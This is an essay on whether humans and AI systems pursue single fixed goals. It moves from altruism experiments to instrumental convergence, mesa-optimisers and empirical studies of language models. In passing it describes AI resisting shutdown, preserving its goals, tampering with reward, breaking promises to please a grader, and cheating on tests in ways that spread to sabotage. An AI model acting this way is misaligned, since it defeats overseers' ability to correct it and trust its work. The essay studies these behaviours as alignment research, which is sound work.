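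Half of the students had seen a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, that showed interests and values very like their own. The rest had seen one with very different answers. Earlier research suggested that people feel more empathy for those who resemble them. If they refused to help, some of the students could go home, while others would have to watch eight more trials. The table gives the two predictions and the results reported in *The Development of Altruism with Special Reference to Human Relationships*.

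| Elaine's interests | If the student refused | Egoist prediction | Altruist prediction | Students who offered to take the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | She could leave | Few help | Few help | 18% |
| Different | She had to keep watching | More help | More help | 64% |
| Similar | She could leave | Few help | Most help | 91% |
| Similar | She had to keep watching | Most help | Most help | 82% |

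The two accounts' predictions differ only for the third row, where the altruist prediction was clearly right. Each group had only 11 women, so the percentages represent 2, 7, 10 and 9 people. Still, if resemblance to Elaine had made no difference, the gap between the first and third rows would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. In-Mind's *Altruism* reports that more than half a dozen experiments have used the same method, with consistent results.

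The students' generosity had limits. In one later version, Batson and his colleagues told volunteers that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even those who felt a lot of empathy tended to leave if they could. This is what we would expect if they cared about the victim but cared more about avoiding pain.

### Better explanations for the egoist

The experiment with Elaine rules out only one selfish motive, and critics soon suggested others.

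Batson's group tested whether students help because they fear that people will think badly of them. Students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and then had a chance to spend time with her. The researchers asked some of them to imagine how Janet felt and others to read objectively. For half of each group, the researchers kept everything secret by having the notes and the reply sealed in envelopes, and Janet would never learn that anyone had refused to meet her. Students who had imagined her feelings offered more time than the others, even when nobody would know.

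Secrecy wouldn't help if the students believed that God was watching. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has systematically tested this version of the hypothesis. It shouldn't be hard to start by checking whether empathy leads to as much helping among people who don't believe in a punishing God as among those who do.

Perhaps the women who resembled Elaine also realised they would keep thinking about her at home. If so, leaving would not have been an escape, and an egoist would also have predicted that they would help. In 2009 Eric Stocks and his colleagues varied how easy people thought it would be to put the victim out of their minds. Empathy was still linked to helping when people expected to forget the victim easily.

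In 1997, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues suggested, more radically, that people who feel close to someone in need stop distinguishing clearly between that person and themselves. They measured this with overlapping circles, much like those in the research on fusion, and by asking people how much they would use the word "we". Batson's group criticised these methods and found in two experiments of its own that empathy still mattered.

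*Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* applies the same idea to fusion, arguing that fusion leads to costly sacrifices because it blurs the difference between helping the group and helping oneself. If a fused soldier is part of the group, perhaps he is saving himself when he dies for it. But choosing a picture of overlapping circles doesn't mean that he thinks he and his comrades are literally one person. He still knows that he is the one who will die. The philosopher Joshua May remarks that anyone who believed he existed in two bodies would be deluded.

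Worries about small samples have also affected this research. In 2018 William McAuliffe and his colleagues ran an online study of 680 people, having published their plan in advance, and found clear support for the link between empathy and helping. This makes the link fairly secure, but doesn't show what motivates the helping. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports that asking people to take another person's perspective did not make them share more real money with that person. The two results are compatible if empathy mainly makes people want to relieve distress, since someone waiting for a share of some money may not be distressed.

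Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of about 18 months would cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult had dropped, even if they had to stop playing with a new toy. Rewarding 20-month-olds for helping seemed to make them less keen to help afterwards, which suggests they had not been helping for a reward. Children seem to start managing their reputations only later, which makes it less likely that these children were helping to win approval.

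Batson concludes that no egoist explanation remains and that altruism must therefore be true. The encyclopedia entry calls this too quick, because nobody has tested every egoist hypothesis, and because people might also help to follow a principle or a social norm, or out of habit. I agree that altruism doesn't follow. But wanting to follow a principle for its own sake would count against egoism just as much, and a habit isn't a selfish goal either. The remaining egoist explanations look increasingly contrived, though the experiments tested only whether people would take mild shocks or give up spare time to help, so they can't show directly why anyone gives up their life.

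### Goals that outrank survival

A hedonist has particular trouble explaining why some people die for others. Guilt and praise come after the act, and someone who dies at once experiences neither. The hedonist can say that the man in the shipwreck found the thought of taking the last place unbearable. But then he must have valued a few minutes of relief above all the pleasures of the rest of his life, or expected guilt to spoil them. This may be true of some people, but it is hard to believe of all of them, since most people who have let others down go on to enjoy much of their lives.

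The claim that survival is everyone's top-level goal is harder to defend. As with suicide, the man's death counts against it whatever his motive, as long as he knew that he would die and expected no afterlife. For example, if he died to escape shame, then escaping shame mattered more to him than staying alive.

So people can have terminal goals that matter more to them than their own survival. Evolution can help to explain how this is possible. For most of human history, the people who went through hunger and danger together were often relatives, or companions whose help they would need again. A mechanism that bound them closely could have spread for either reason, and it could still work on soldiers who met a few months ago. (Armies and nations encourage this by talking of brothers and of the motherland.)

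Such a mechanism doesn't determine what a person will become attached to. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz point out that people can learn to want somebody else's well-being because they are rewarded for helping, and can then want it for its own sake. This is close to shard theory's account of friendship. On both accounts, the goal depends on a person's experiences as well as on the inherited mechanism. Researchers have studied people's fusion with their battalions and religions, but also with democracy, gun rights and Cecil, a lion that a hunter killed in Zimbabwe in 2015. Natural selection can't have favoured caring about gun rights or Cecil in particular, because neither existed when our distant ancestors were alive.

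## Whether artificial agents should be modelled as pursuing one goal

People can become attached to a battalion, a religion or an animal, and their most important goals at forty may be ones they didn't have at twenty. Many AI theorists nevertheless model a very capable artificial agent as having one terminal goal that never changes. The stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It may be good at chess, proving theorems and guessing what people are thinking, but it uses these abilities only when doing so will lead to more paperclips.

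Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any terminal goal, even counting the grains of sand on an island. This claim is about which agents are possible, so it leaves open whether the agents people build will have one fixed goal.

### The wrapper

In 2022 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the standard model as a "wrapper". An outer layer holds the goal and decides when to use each of the agent's abilities. The goal doesn't explain those abilities, since wanting paperclips doesn't make an agent good at chess. Nothing the agent learns while playing chess or talking to people can change the goal.

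Humans became far more capable than other apes without a wrapper that keeps their goals fixed, so nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect an AI to have one. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty, and she needn't regard either change as a loss. A mind with a wrapper would keep the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship for ever and use everything it learned later to serve that idea.

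The objection is mainly that the goal is fixed. A machine with friendship, music and knowledge as its terminal goals would have three goals, but it would still have a wrapper if nothing could change their relative importance. So evidence that animals have many goals doesn't settle this dispute. Evidence that goals change with experience, such as shard theory's account of how people come to value their friends, is more relevant.

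If an agent's goals can change in response to reasons, people might be able to talk it out of a terrible plan. An agent with a wrapper that keeps its goal fixed could understand their arguments perfectly and still carry on with the plan.

### Pressure to settle on one goal

Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, replied that an agent's goals may well start out unstable, but the agent then has a reason to make them stable. He imagined a woman, Alice, who turns into a werewolf with very different goals at every full moon. If human-Alice spends ten hours a month planting an orchard and werewolf-Alice spends ten hours a month digging it up, after a year they have spent 240 hours and have no orchard. Human-Alice would do better to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. Alternatively, the two could agree to divide the field and become a single agent that always keeps to the agreement. Both would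 prefer to have one stable goal from now on, although they disagree about whose it should be.

The drinker who pours away the whisky in the morning is in a similar position, so humans face this kind of pressure too. But it is strongest when one goal destroys what another has built, and many changes of goal don't involve that. Bostrom points out that somebody may decide to have a child while expecting to come to value the child in a way that she doesn't yet. An agreement between conflicting goals also needn't produce a single utility function, since it could work like the market in which a trade goes ahead only if nobody loses.

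According to nostalgebraist, an intelligent agent would have good reason not to turn itself into a single-minded maximiser. Engineers who train neural networks usually check the result and try again if they find that the data were faulty or the score was misleading. A capable AI should see the same danger in its own case, because if it committed itself to a slightly wrong goal and pursued it without limit, it could lose most of what it now cares about.

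This is a good reason for the agent to be careful, but it may only delay the change. With plenty of time and a reliable way to check the new goal, the agent might go ahead. It would then have preserved its own values, which might not be ours. Humans are weak evidence about what such an agent would do, because we can't rewrite our own brains, whereas an AI might be able to edit its program or train a successor.

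A second reply to nostalgebraist is that an agent can have large effects only if its actions work towards the same result. Nobody can build a dam by pouring concrete on some days and breaking it up on others. This is true, but the builder needs to be consistent only about the dam, and only until she finishes it, after which she can pursue an unrelated goal. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* similarly notes that animals behave coherently for long periods while balancing several competing objectives.

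The third reply is that a mind without a fixed goal could still be dangerous. A student who doesn't know what she wants to do in life has good reason to save money and stay healthy, because both will help whatever she decides. Similarly, an AI whose goals kept changing might still try to gain resources and avoid being switched off. This seems right, but nostalgebraist claimed only that such an AI would be much less bad than one with a wrapper.

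### What almost any goal requires

The student's reasoning is an example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some instrumental goals are useful for so many terminal goals that we can expect most intelligent agents to pursue them. He discusses five:

- staying in existence
- keeping the same terminal goals
- becoming more intelligent
- improving technology
- acquiring resources

An agent that wants something to happen in the future can usually help bring it about if the agent still exists then. It therefore has a reason to survive, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

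Even a modest goal can lead an agent to want more and more resources. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. When it has made them, there is still a small chance that it has miscounted. Suppose this chance is 1 per cent, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If checking has no downside and the machine has nothing better to do, it will never stop, and it may want more equipment to check with. But if the machine treats each check as being as bad as a 0.1-point fall in the probability of success, it will stop after one. As Bostrom recognises, the conclusion depends heavily on resources being easy to acquire.

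Alex Turner, one of the two researchers who proposed shard theory, has proved a related result about goals chosen at random. Suppose, for example, that an agent can let somebody switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose between three others. If we assign each of the four states a value at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent should stay on for three-quarters of the possible goals. Developers don't choose goals at random, however, so we can't use the result to estimate how often a real AI would resist being switched off.

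Bostrom's argument implies that an agent should give up its life whenever its death would serve its goals better, so it is consistent with a soldier dying for his comrades. Suppose a robot's only goal is to save people from fires. If it holds up a falling beam, six people will escape, but the beam will crush the robot. If it leaves, those six will die, but it can expect to save four others before it wears out. It should hold up the beam, but if it could expect to save ten others, it should leave. If an identical robot were ready to take over its work, its own survival would hardly matter. A similar calculation applies to a worker bee that stings a bear, although the bee doesn't need to do the calculation itself.

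Self-sacrifice refutes the stronger claim that any intelligent creature will put its own survival first. But humans and animals aren't a good test of Bostrom's argument. A rabbit runs from a fox without working out that staying alive will help it get food. People, too, usually value their lives for their own sake. An AI might have no such attachment, and then its reasons to survive would depend entirely on its goals, how long they would take to achieve and whether anyone else would achieve them.

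An agent that is willing to die may still refuse to change its goals. Many martyrs, for example, accepted death when they could have lived by giving up their faith. Bostrom thinks that, for software, keeping its goals is in a sense more fundamental than surviving, because a program can copy itself and the copies will carry on its work only if they have the same goals. He allows for exceptions, since an agent might adopt a new terminal goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it, or drop part of a goal that took a lot of storage and was unlikely ever to matter.

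### What consistent choices imply

Some theorists have argued from consistency alone that a highly intelligent AI must be goal-directed. They say that such an agent won't let anyone use it as a money pump, so its choices must fit a utility function. They conclude that it must be trying to bring about whatever that function ranks highest.

Rohin Shah rejects the last step because any behaviour, including a robot's twitching, fits some utility function. He also considers a world without chance, in which an agent knows exactly what each action will lead to. In that world, the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions require little more than transitivity, meaning that the agent's preferences don't run in a circle. It would be very odd if that were enough to conclude that a machine will try to take over the world.

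An agent can avoid being exploited without having any goals. For example, a machine that refuses every trade will never lose money by trading. Bostrom sees no strong general reason for even an agent with goals to remove every inconsistency from its probability estimates. If the agent rarely meets anyone clever enough to exploit these inconsistencies, correcting them may not be worth the effort.

Some of Shah's critics reply that he has misunderstood the argument. They say it starts with an agent that already cares about outcomes and shows how that agent should choose. Shah accepts that version, but it can't explain why an AI would care about outcomes.

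A better reply is that training tends to remove wasteful behaviour. If developers reward a delivery robot for parcels that arrive, a robot that drives in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove the habit. The same process should remove many other inconsistencies that waste time or fuel. This is a good reason to expect some AI systems to pursue results in the world consistently. But it depends on what developers reward, and the mathematics of consistent choice would be the same if they rewarded something else. Shah himself expects people to build goal-directed AI, partly because it will be useful.

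Training on results may also produce goals narrower than the theorists assume. Chess programs play far better than any human, yet they haven't tried to shut down other programs on the same computer to get more memory. Their goal, if they have one, concerns positions on a board. A chess program could conceivably learn to use so much memory that the operating system closed other programs, if this improved its play. It would then affect the outside world while representing only chess.

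It is reasonable to model an agent as pursuing one goal if its developers have trained it hard on one kind of result, at least while it is working on that kind of task. The claim that everything the agent does, in any situation, serves a single goal is much stronger. Experiments such as the "hot mess" studies are the way to find out whether AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable.

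### Evolution as a model of training

The other main argument about the goals of AI is an analogy with human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains, they return to the taste for sugar, which now leads people to eat ice cream, a food that didn't exist when the taste evolved. They expect training to give AI systems preferences just as far from what the developers intended. *The Standard Analogy* draws a similar lesson from the fact that fitness is not among human motives.

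Training adjusts a machine-learning system until it scores well. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and his colleagues argued that this may produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They called such a system a mesa-optimiser. Its goal could be anything that led to high scores during training, not necessarily scoring well.

Human evolution shows that this kind of mismatch is possible, and one example is enough for that. To say how likely it is in AI, we need to know how closely training resembles evolution. There are several important differences:

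- **Developers choose what a system learns from.** *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* therefore compares training to the breeding of dogs from wolves. Breeders can decide which traits they want and arrange the animals' surroundings to suit.
- **An AI may understand the intended goal early on.** Selection couldn't make our ancestors aim at inclusive fitness, because they had no such concept. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* notes that AI systems will probably have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness much earlier in their development.
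- **Developers can test for the wrong goal.** They can create situations in which the intended goal and a likely substitute lead to different actions, as moving the cheese did for the mouse that always went left.
- **Developers can change a system that fails.** They can look inside it, to a limited extent, and train it again.

These differences make the analogy much weaker as a prediction, but each has limits. Our ancestors may not have understood fitness, but they understood what grandchildren were. Having many grandchildren approximates fitness fairly well, yet most people don't organise their lives around it. So lacking the concept of fitness can't fully explain why we didn't evolve to have it as a goal.

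A more serious limit of testing is that developers can't safely give an AI a real chance to seize power over everyone, and a capable AI may recognise a fake one. Tests may therefore be unable to reproduce the situation in which its goals matter most. Retraining can also fail if it changes how a system behaves in the tests but not elsewhere. How serious these problems are depends partly on how carefully developers work, and competition gives them reasons to hurry.

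*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* draws the opposite conclusion from the evidence. It argues that humans are an enormous success by evolution's standard, since there are billions of us, and that contraception isn't new, since people had something like condoms at least 5,000 years ago. This is a fair reply to the claim that human goals no longer serve reproduction, but it isn't evidence that people aim at fitness. The size of the population also mostly reflects conditions in which contraception was less reliable and less widely available than it is now. In many rich countries, people have too few children to replace themselves.

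### Whether training on reward creates a desire for reward

The analogy with evolution also counts against the common fear that an AI trained on reward will want reward. If selecting for fitness didn't make humans want fitness, rewarding an AI needn't make it want reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) applied shard theory's view of reward to AI. A robot rewarded for picking up litter might come to care about litter without ever thinking about the reward.

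Turner predicted that systems trained this way wouldn't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. *When is reward ever the optimization target* replies that simple training can produce an inner process that does pursue reward. The argument concerns an agent that has learned to change its choice after five failures in a row. A simplified version shows why five might be the right number. Suppose there are two slot machines. At any time one pays out half the time and the other never does, and occasionally they swap. Before a run of failures, the agent puts the odds of a recent swap at 1 to 20. Each failure doubles those odds, because a failure is certain if the machines have swapped and has a probability of only ½ if they haven't. The odds are 16 to 20 after four failures and 32 to 20 after five, so the agent should switch after the fifth.

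An agent that learned this rule would act as if it were calculating probabilities to get the most reward, but it might only be counting to five. To find out, an experimenter could change how often the machines give a reward and see whether the agent adjusts straight away or has to learn a new number.

Unlike Turner's robot, language models read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before developers start rewarding them for completing tasks. Turner had argued that reward-seeking was unlikely because a system wouldn't know about reward early in its training. Turner now accepts that this argument doesn't apply to language models, and thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, though still not what training normally produces. Turner thinks a model that cheats on a programming test has usually found an unintended way to do well at the task, which isn't the same as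 wanting the reward signal itself. When Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards tampering with its own reward, the model tampered with it in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

More recent evidence suggests that reward can still become important to a model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026) changed what models believed about the grader, the person or program that scores their work. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards one style of code while another authority, such as the company's leaders, prefers a different style. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If the first copy used the style its grader rewards 70 per cent of the time, and the second copy used that same style 30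 per cent of the time, the gap in the grader's favour would be 40 percentage points.

The tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of its training on rewarded tasks, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap between them stayed small. In another test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether a late version kept its promise than on whether an early version did.

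The experiment resembles the contingency degradation test given to the marmosets. It is good evidence that the late versions' behaviour depended on beliefs about reward, but it doesn't show that reward was their top-level goal, or even a terminal one. As Højmark and colleagues say, a model might please the grader only to achieve something else, such as keeping developers from changing it.

Such a model could also pursue different kinds of reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes between a system that seeks as much reward as possible over a whole task and one that seeks only the reward for its current action. The two would usually behave alike, so training might produce either. The second might be less likely to try to take power, because it optimises for one action at a time.

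Even an AI that faithfully pursued what people rewarded could end up with the wrong goal, because people reward useful means as well as the ends they care about. For example, they might reward a household robot for finding keys because keys open doors, and end up with a robot that hoards keys. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which even slight confusion of instrumental goals with terminal goals leads to very bad results.

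## Tests for goals in current AI systems

Theorists who expect a very capable AI to pursue a single goal usually also expect AI systems to become more coherent as they become more intelligent. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tried to test this with a survey that compared AI models with animals, people and organisations. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, reported the survey alongside experiments on language models.

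### Ranking animals, people and machines

Four people each drew up a list: one of machine-learning models, one of non-human organisms, one of well-known people and one of institutions such as companies and governments. Five raters sorted all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entry's behaviour and how free that behaviour was of self-sabotage. In every category, the entries judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent.

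All 11 raters knew Sohl-Dickstein and had a background in neuroscience or machine learning. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein called the results suggestive, which seems right.

Some raters may have judged how easy each thing's behaviour is to describe, rather than how far it pursues a goal. A thirsty rat in a box may well learn to press a lever that releases water, while an oak short of water never will. The oak's behaviour is simpler, but the rat has the better claim to a goal. The choice of organisations may also have affected the result. People asked for well-known organisations will think of some that are very clever and some that are very single-minded, but seldom of any that are neither. This alone can make cleverness and single-mindedness look opposed.

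Even if more intelligent things are less coherent, they aren't necessarily less dangerous. People are probably less coherent than amoebas, but they kill amoebas when they pour bleach down a sink.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele and colleagues replaced the raters' opinions with measurements. They reasoned that an AI with the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while an AI with no stable goal should go wrong in different ways. They gave a model the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split its average error into two parts:

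error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the right answer. Variance measures how widely the answers spread around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose that the right answer to a question is 10. The table shows three models that get it wrong in different ways.

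| Model's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 half the time, 14 half the time | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 8 half the time, 12 half the time | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

(For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.)

The study was done in the summer of 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems with automatic tests, and questions about AI safety. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

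In all these settings, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this. But the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, yet error-incoherence was much higher in the longer ones.

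The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they seem to have learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

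Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. For the model in the second row of the table, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. This works for exam questions, but not for actions an AI has already taken, such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

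### Whether the ratio measures goal pursuit

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, argues that error-incoherence is weak evidence about goals. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 is almost always right, but its error-incoherence is almost 1 because nearly all of its small error comes from variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0.

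The programming tasks illustrate the problem. Each automatic test counts as 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a test with probability p, then over many attempts

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single test, error-incoherence is the pass rate. If a model's pass rate rises from 50% to 90%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, whatever the model is trying to do. This makes error-incoherence a poor way to compare an accurate model with an inaccurate one. The link to the pass rate doesn't easily explain the finding about length, though, because models were generally less accurate on the questions that took them longer.

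The critique also disputes the claim that larger models are often more incoherent. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions. A member of the research team replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because the team had measured only whether errors were consistent across attempts. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI.

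The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Measuring bias requires tasks with a clear right answer. Hägele and colleagues believe that developers' training had not rewarded the wrong thing on these tasks. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve. A model that had learned to pass the automatic tests without fixing the fault would have been scored as making no errors, even if it cheated consistently, and a model that hid a harmful goal could have answered every question correctly.

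### Preferences as incentives

Other researchers look for goals in models' stated preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function would fit the answers. They found that the answers were highly consistent, and more so in larger models. They also found some preferences that developers hadn't intended, such as valuing the lives of people of some nationalities above others.

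A utility function that fits one set of choices may not fit others. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by making outcomes better or worse. If a model chooses a new nature reserve over a new hospital half the time, it should choose a better protected reserve over the hospital at least as often. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 other outcomes 20 times. A model passed a comparison with another outcome if it never chose a better version over that outcome less often than a worse one.

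Models passed 59.5 per cent of these comparisons on average. The best result was 80.1 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with time to reason. Time to reason also helped all three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the largest, at 58.6 per cent, did worse than the middle-sized one, at 74.3 per cent. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so the failures don't mean that they couldn't tell which version was better.

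The test is strict in that one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, but lenient in that a model passes if the improvements make no difference to its choices. Opus 4.6's choices changed unusually little from one version to the next, which may have helped its score. The models' choices still showed a reliable trend in 77 per cent of comparisons. The models have something like preferences, but these are less orderly than a utility function.

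A stated preference might also have no influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven language models with an experiment that resembles outcome devaluation in rats. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries, and fitted a ranking to its choices. The ranking correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices they had held back from the fitting.

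Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. It was told that each task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In one version of the instructions, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing what the sponsor had offered. The table compares the effect of the sponsor's offer with the effects of other changes to the instructions.

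| First version | Second version | How often the first version won |
|---|---|---|
| Offer of a preferred outcome | Offer of an outcome low in the ranking | 51.2% |
| Strong urging to do well | No urging | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Offer to fund something harmful | No outcome offered | 40.5% |

Offering the models outcomes they preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. Larger gaps in the ranking didn't help either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than offering nothing. Urging the models did improve their work, so the lack of effect can't be explained by the models already doing their best or by the judges being unable to recognise better work.

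The experiment is good evidence that these rankings don't work as general incentives, but much weaker evidence that the models have no goals. A rat that worked equally hard whatever the value of its food would seem to be acting from habit, but equal effort can also serve a goal. A professional translator may take as much care for a charity she dislikes as for one she supports, because her goal is to translate well. A model that aims to follow its instructions would behave in the same way, and so would one that didn't believe the sponsor was real.

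Some outcomes did affect the models' work, which got worse when the researchers offered to fund something harmful, even after they removed outright refusals. They had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose. Zhou and Ackerman also mention a study by Slama and others in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal. A preference may therefore guide a model's choices and advice but not make it try harder at an unrelated task.

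*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' stated preferences to predict their choices in the last round of several games, when they no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with.

### Effort towards a given goal

Researchers can avoid guessing what a model wants by giving it a goal and seeing how hard it tries. The difficulty is to separate effort from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with the score

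goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The model couldn't see the blocks' heights, but it could measure them as often as it liked with an unreliable ruler. Suppose that random pairs make towers of 15 cm on average, and that a model which measures as well as it can would reach 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, its score is

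(16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5

The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of the task separately, for example by asking it only to find the height of one block. A less capable model can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities. Maximum entropy goal-directedness does not adjust for ability.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1, but most models scored below 1 on some tasks. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring scores up to 1.

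The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and the order was similar when the researchers made a tower fall and watched whether the model rebuilt it. This suggests that the score measures a fairly general tendency rather than a quirk of one task. But the score covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers may have trained the same models to be brief or to finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early could be trading one goal against another, as a tired animal does.

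*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, had to find its way through simple mazes. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always collected the key and reached the exit. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still collected the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. This behaviour is similar to that of the household robot that hoards keys, but milder. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys go with progress.

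The researchers also looked for a representation of the goal inside the model. They trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. This network identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and placed the exit close to its true position. The researchers worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map, and 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58 per cent were correct on the reconstructed map. These may have been sensible moves by a model that was mistaken about its surroundings, as the players were when they didn't know that their own clicks brought the pirates. But the model had only four directions to choose from, so some of the matches must be accidental.

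To count as a goal, a representation must also help cause the behaviour. When the researchers altered activity in a single layer, at the places they had used to read the map, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. So the model carries information about where the exit is, but the experiment hasn't established how it uses that information.

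### Goals that models choose for themselves

In most of these tests, someone else supplied the goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let people and models choose their own goals. On each turn of a game, a player picked one of six potions and then tried to guess its recipe. Some potions needed two ingredients and others needed four. After 144 turns, the players took a surprise test on all the recipes. The 175 human players received no extra reward for learning them.

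People gradually worked through the potions, and once they had solved several they often practised them in rotation. Most of the five models repeated the same potion more than people did. GPT-5 and Qwen3 kept making potions they had already solved, so they succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the surprise test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were much closer to people's, and it learned nearly every recipe. Fifty runs of one model were also more alike than different people were.

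Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. That may be too strong, because nobody told the models that the purpose was to learn all six recipes. A model that interpreted the task as making potions successfully would have done the same. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-5's drop on the final test, so its narrow choices may have been partly due to limited reasoning. The overall conclusion didn't change when GPT-5.4 played the same version of the game as the people had.

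### Cheating and newer models

Clearer cases of reward hacking occur when models cheat on the tests developers use to grade them. These cases matter here because the cheating is often systematic. A model that repeatedly finds ways to pass without doing the work isn't failing at random, so an industrial accident is a poor analogy. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 suggest that a model's behaviour can also come to depend on what it believes the grader rewards.

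But a desire for high scores doesn't explain everything these models do. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) discusses a study by MacDiarmid and others of models that learned to cheat during training. The models went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people, neither of which they needed to do to get high scores. When the researchers told models during training that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider bad behaviour disappeared. If high scores had been their only goal, permission to cheat should have made little difference. The proposed explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with being a bad character, and that permission breaks the association.

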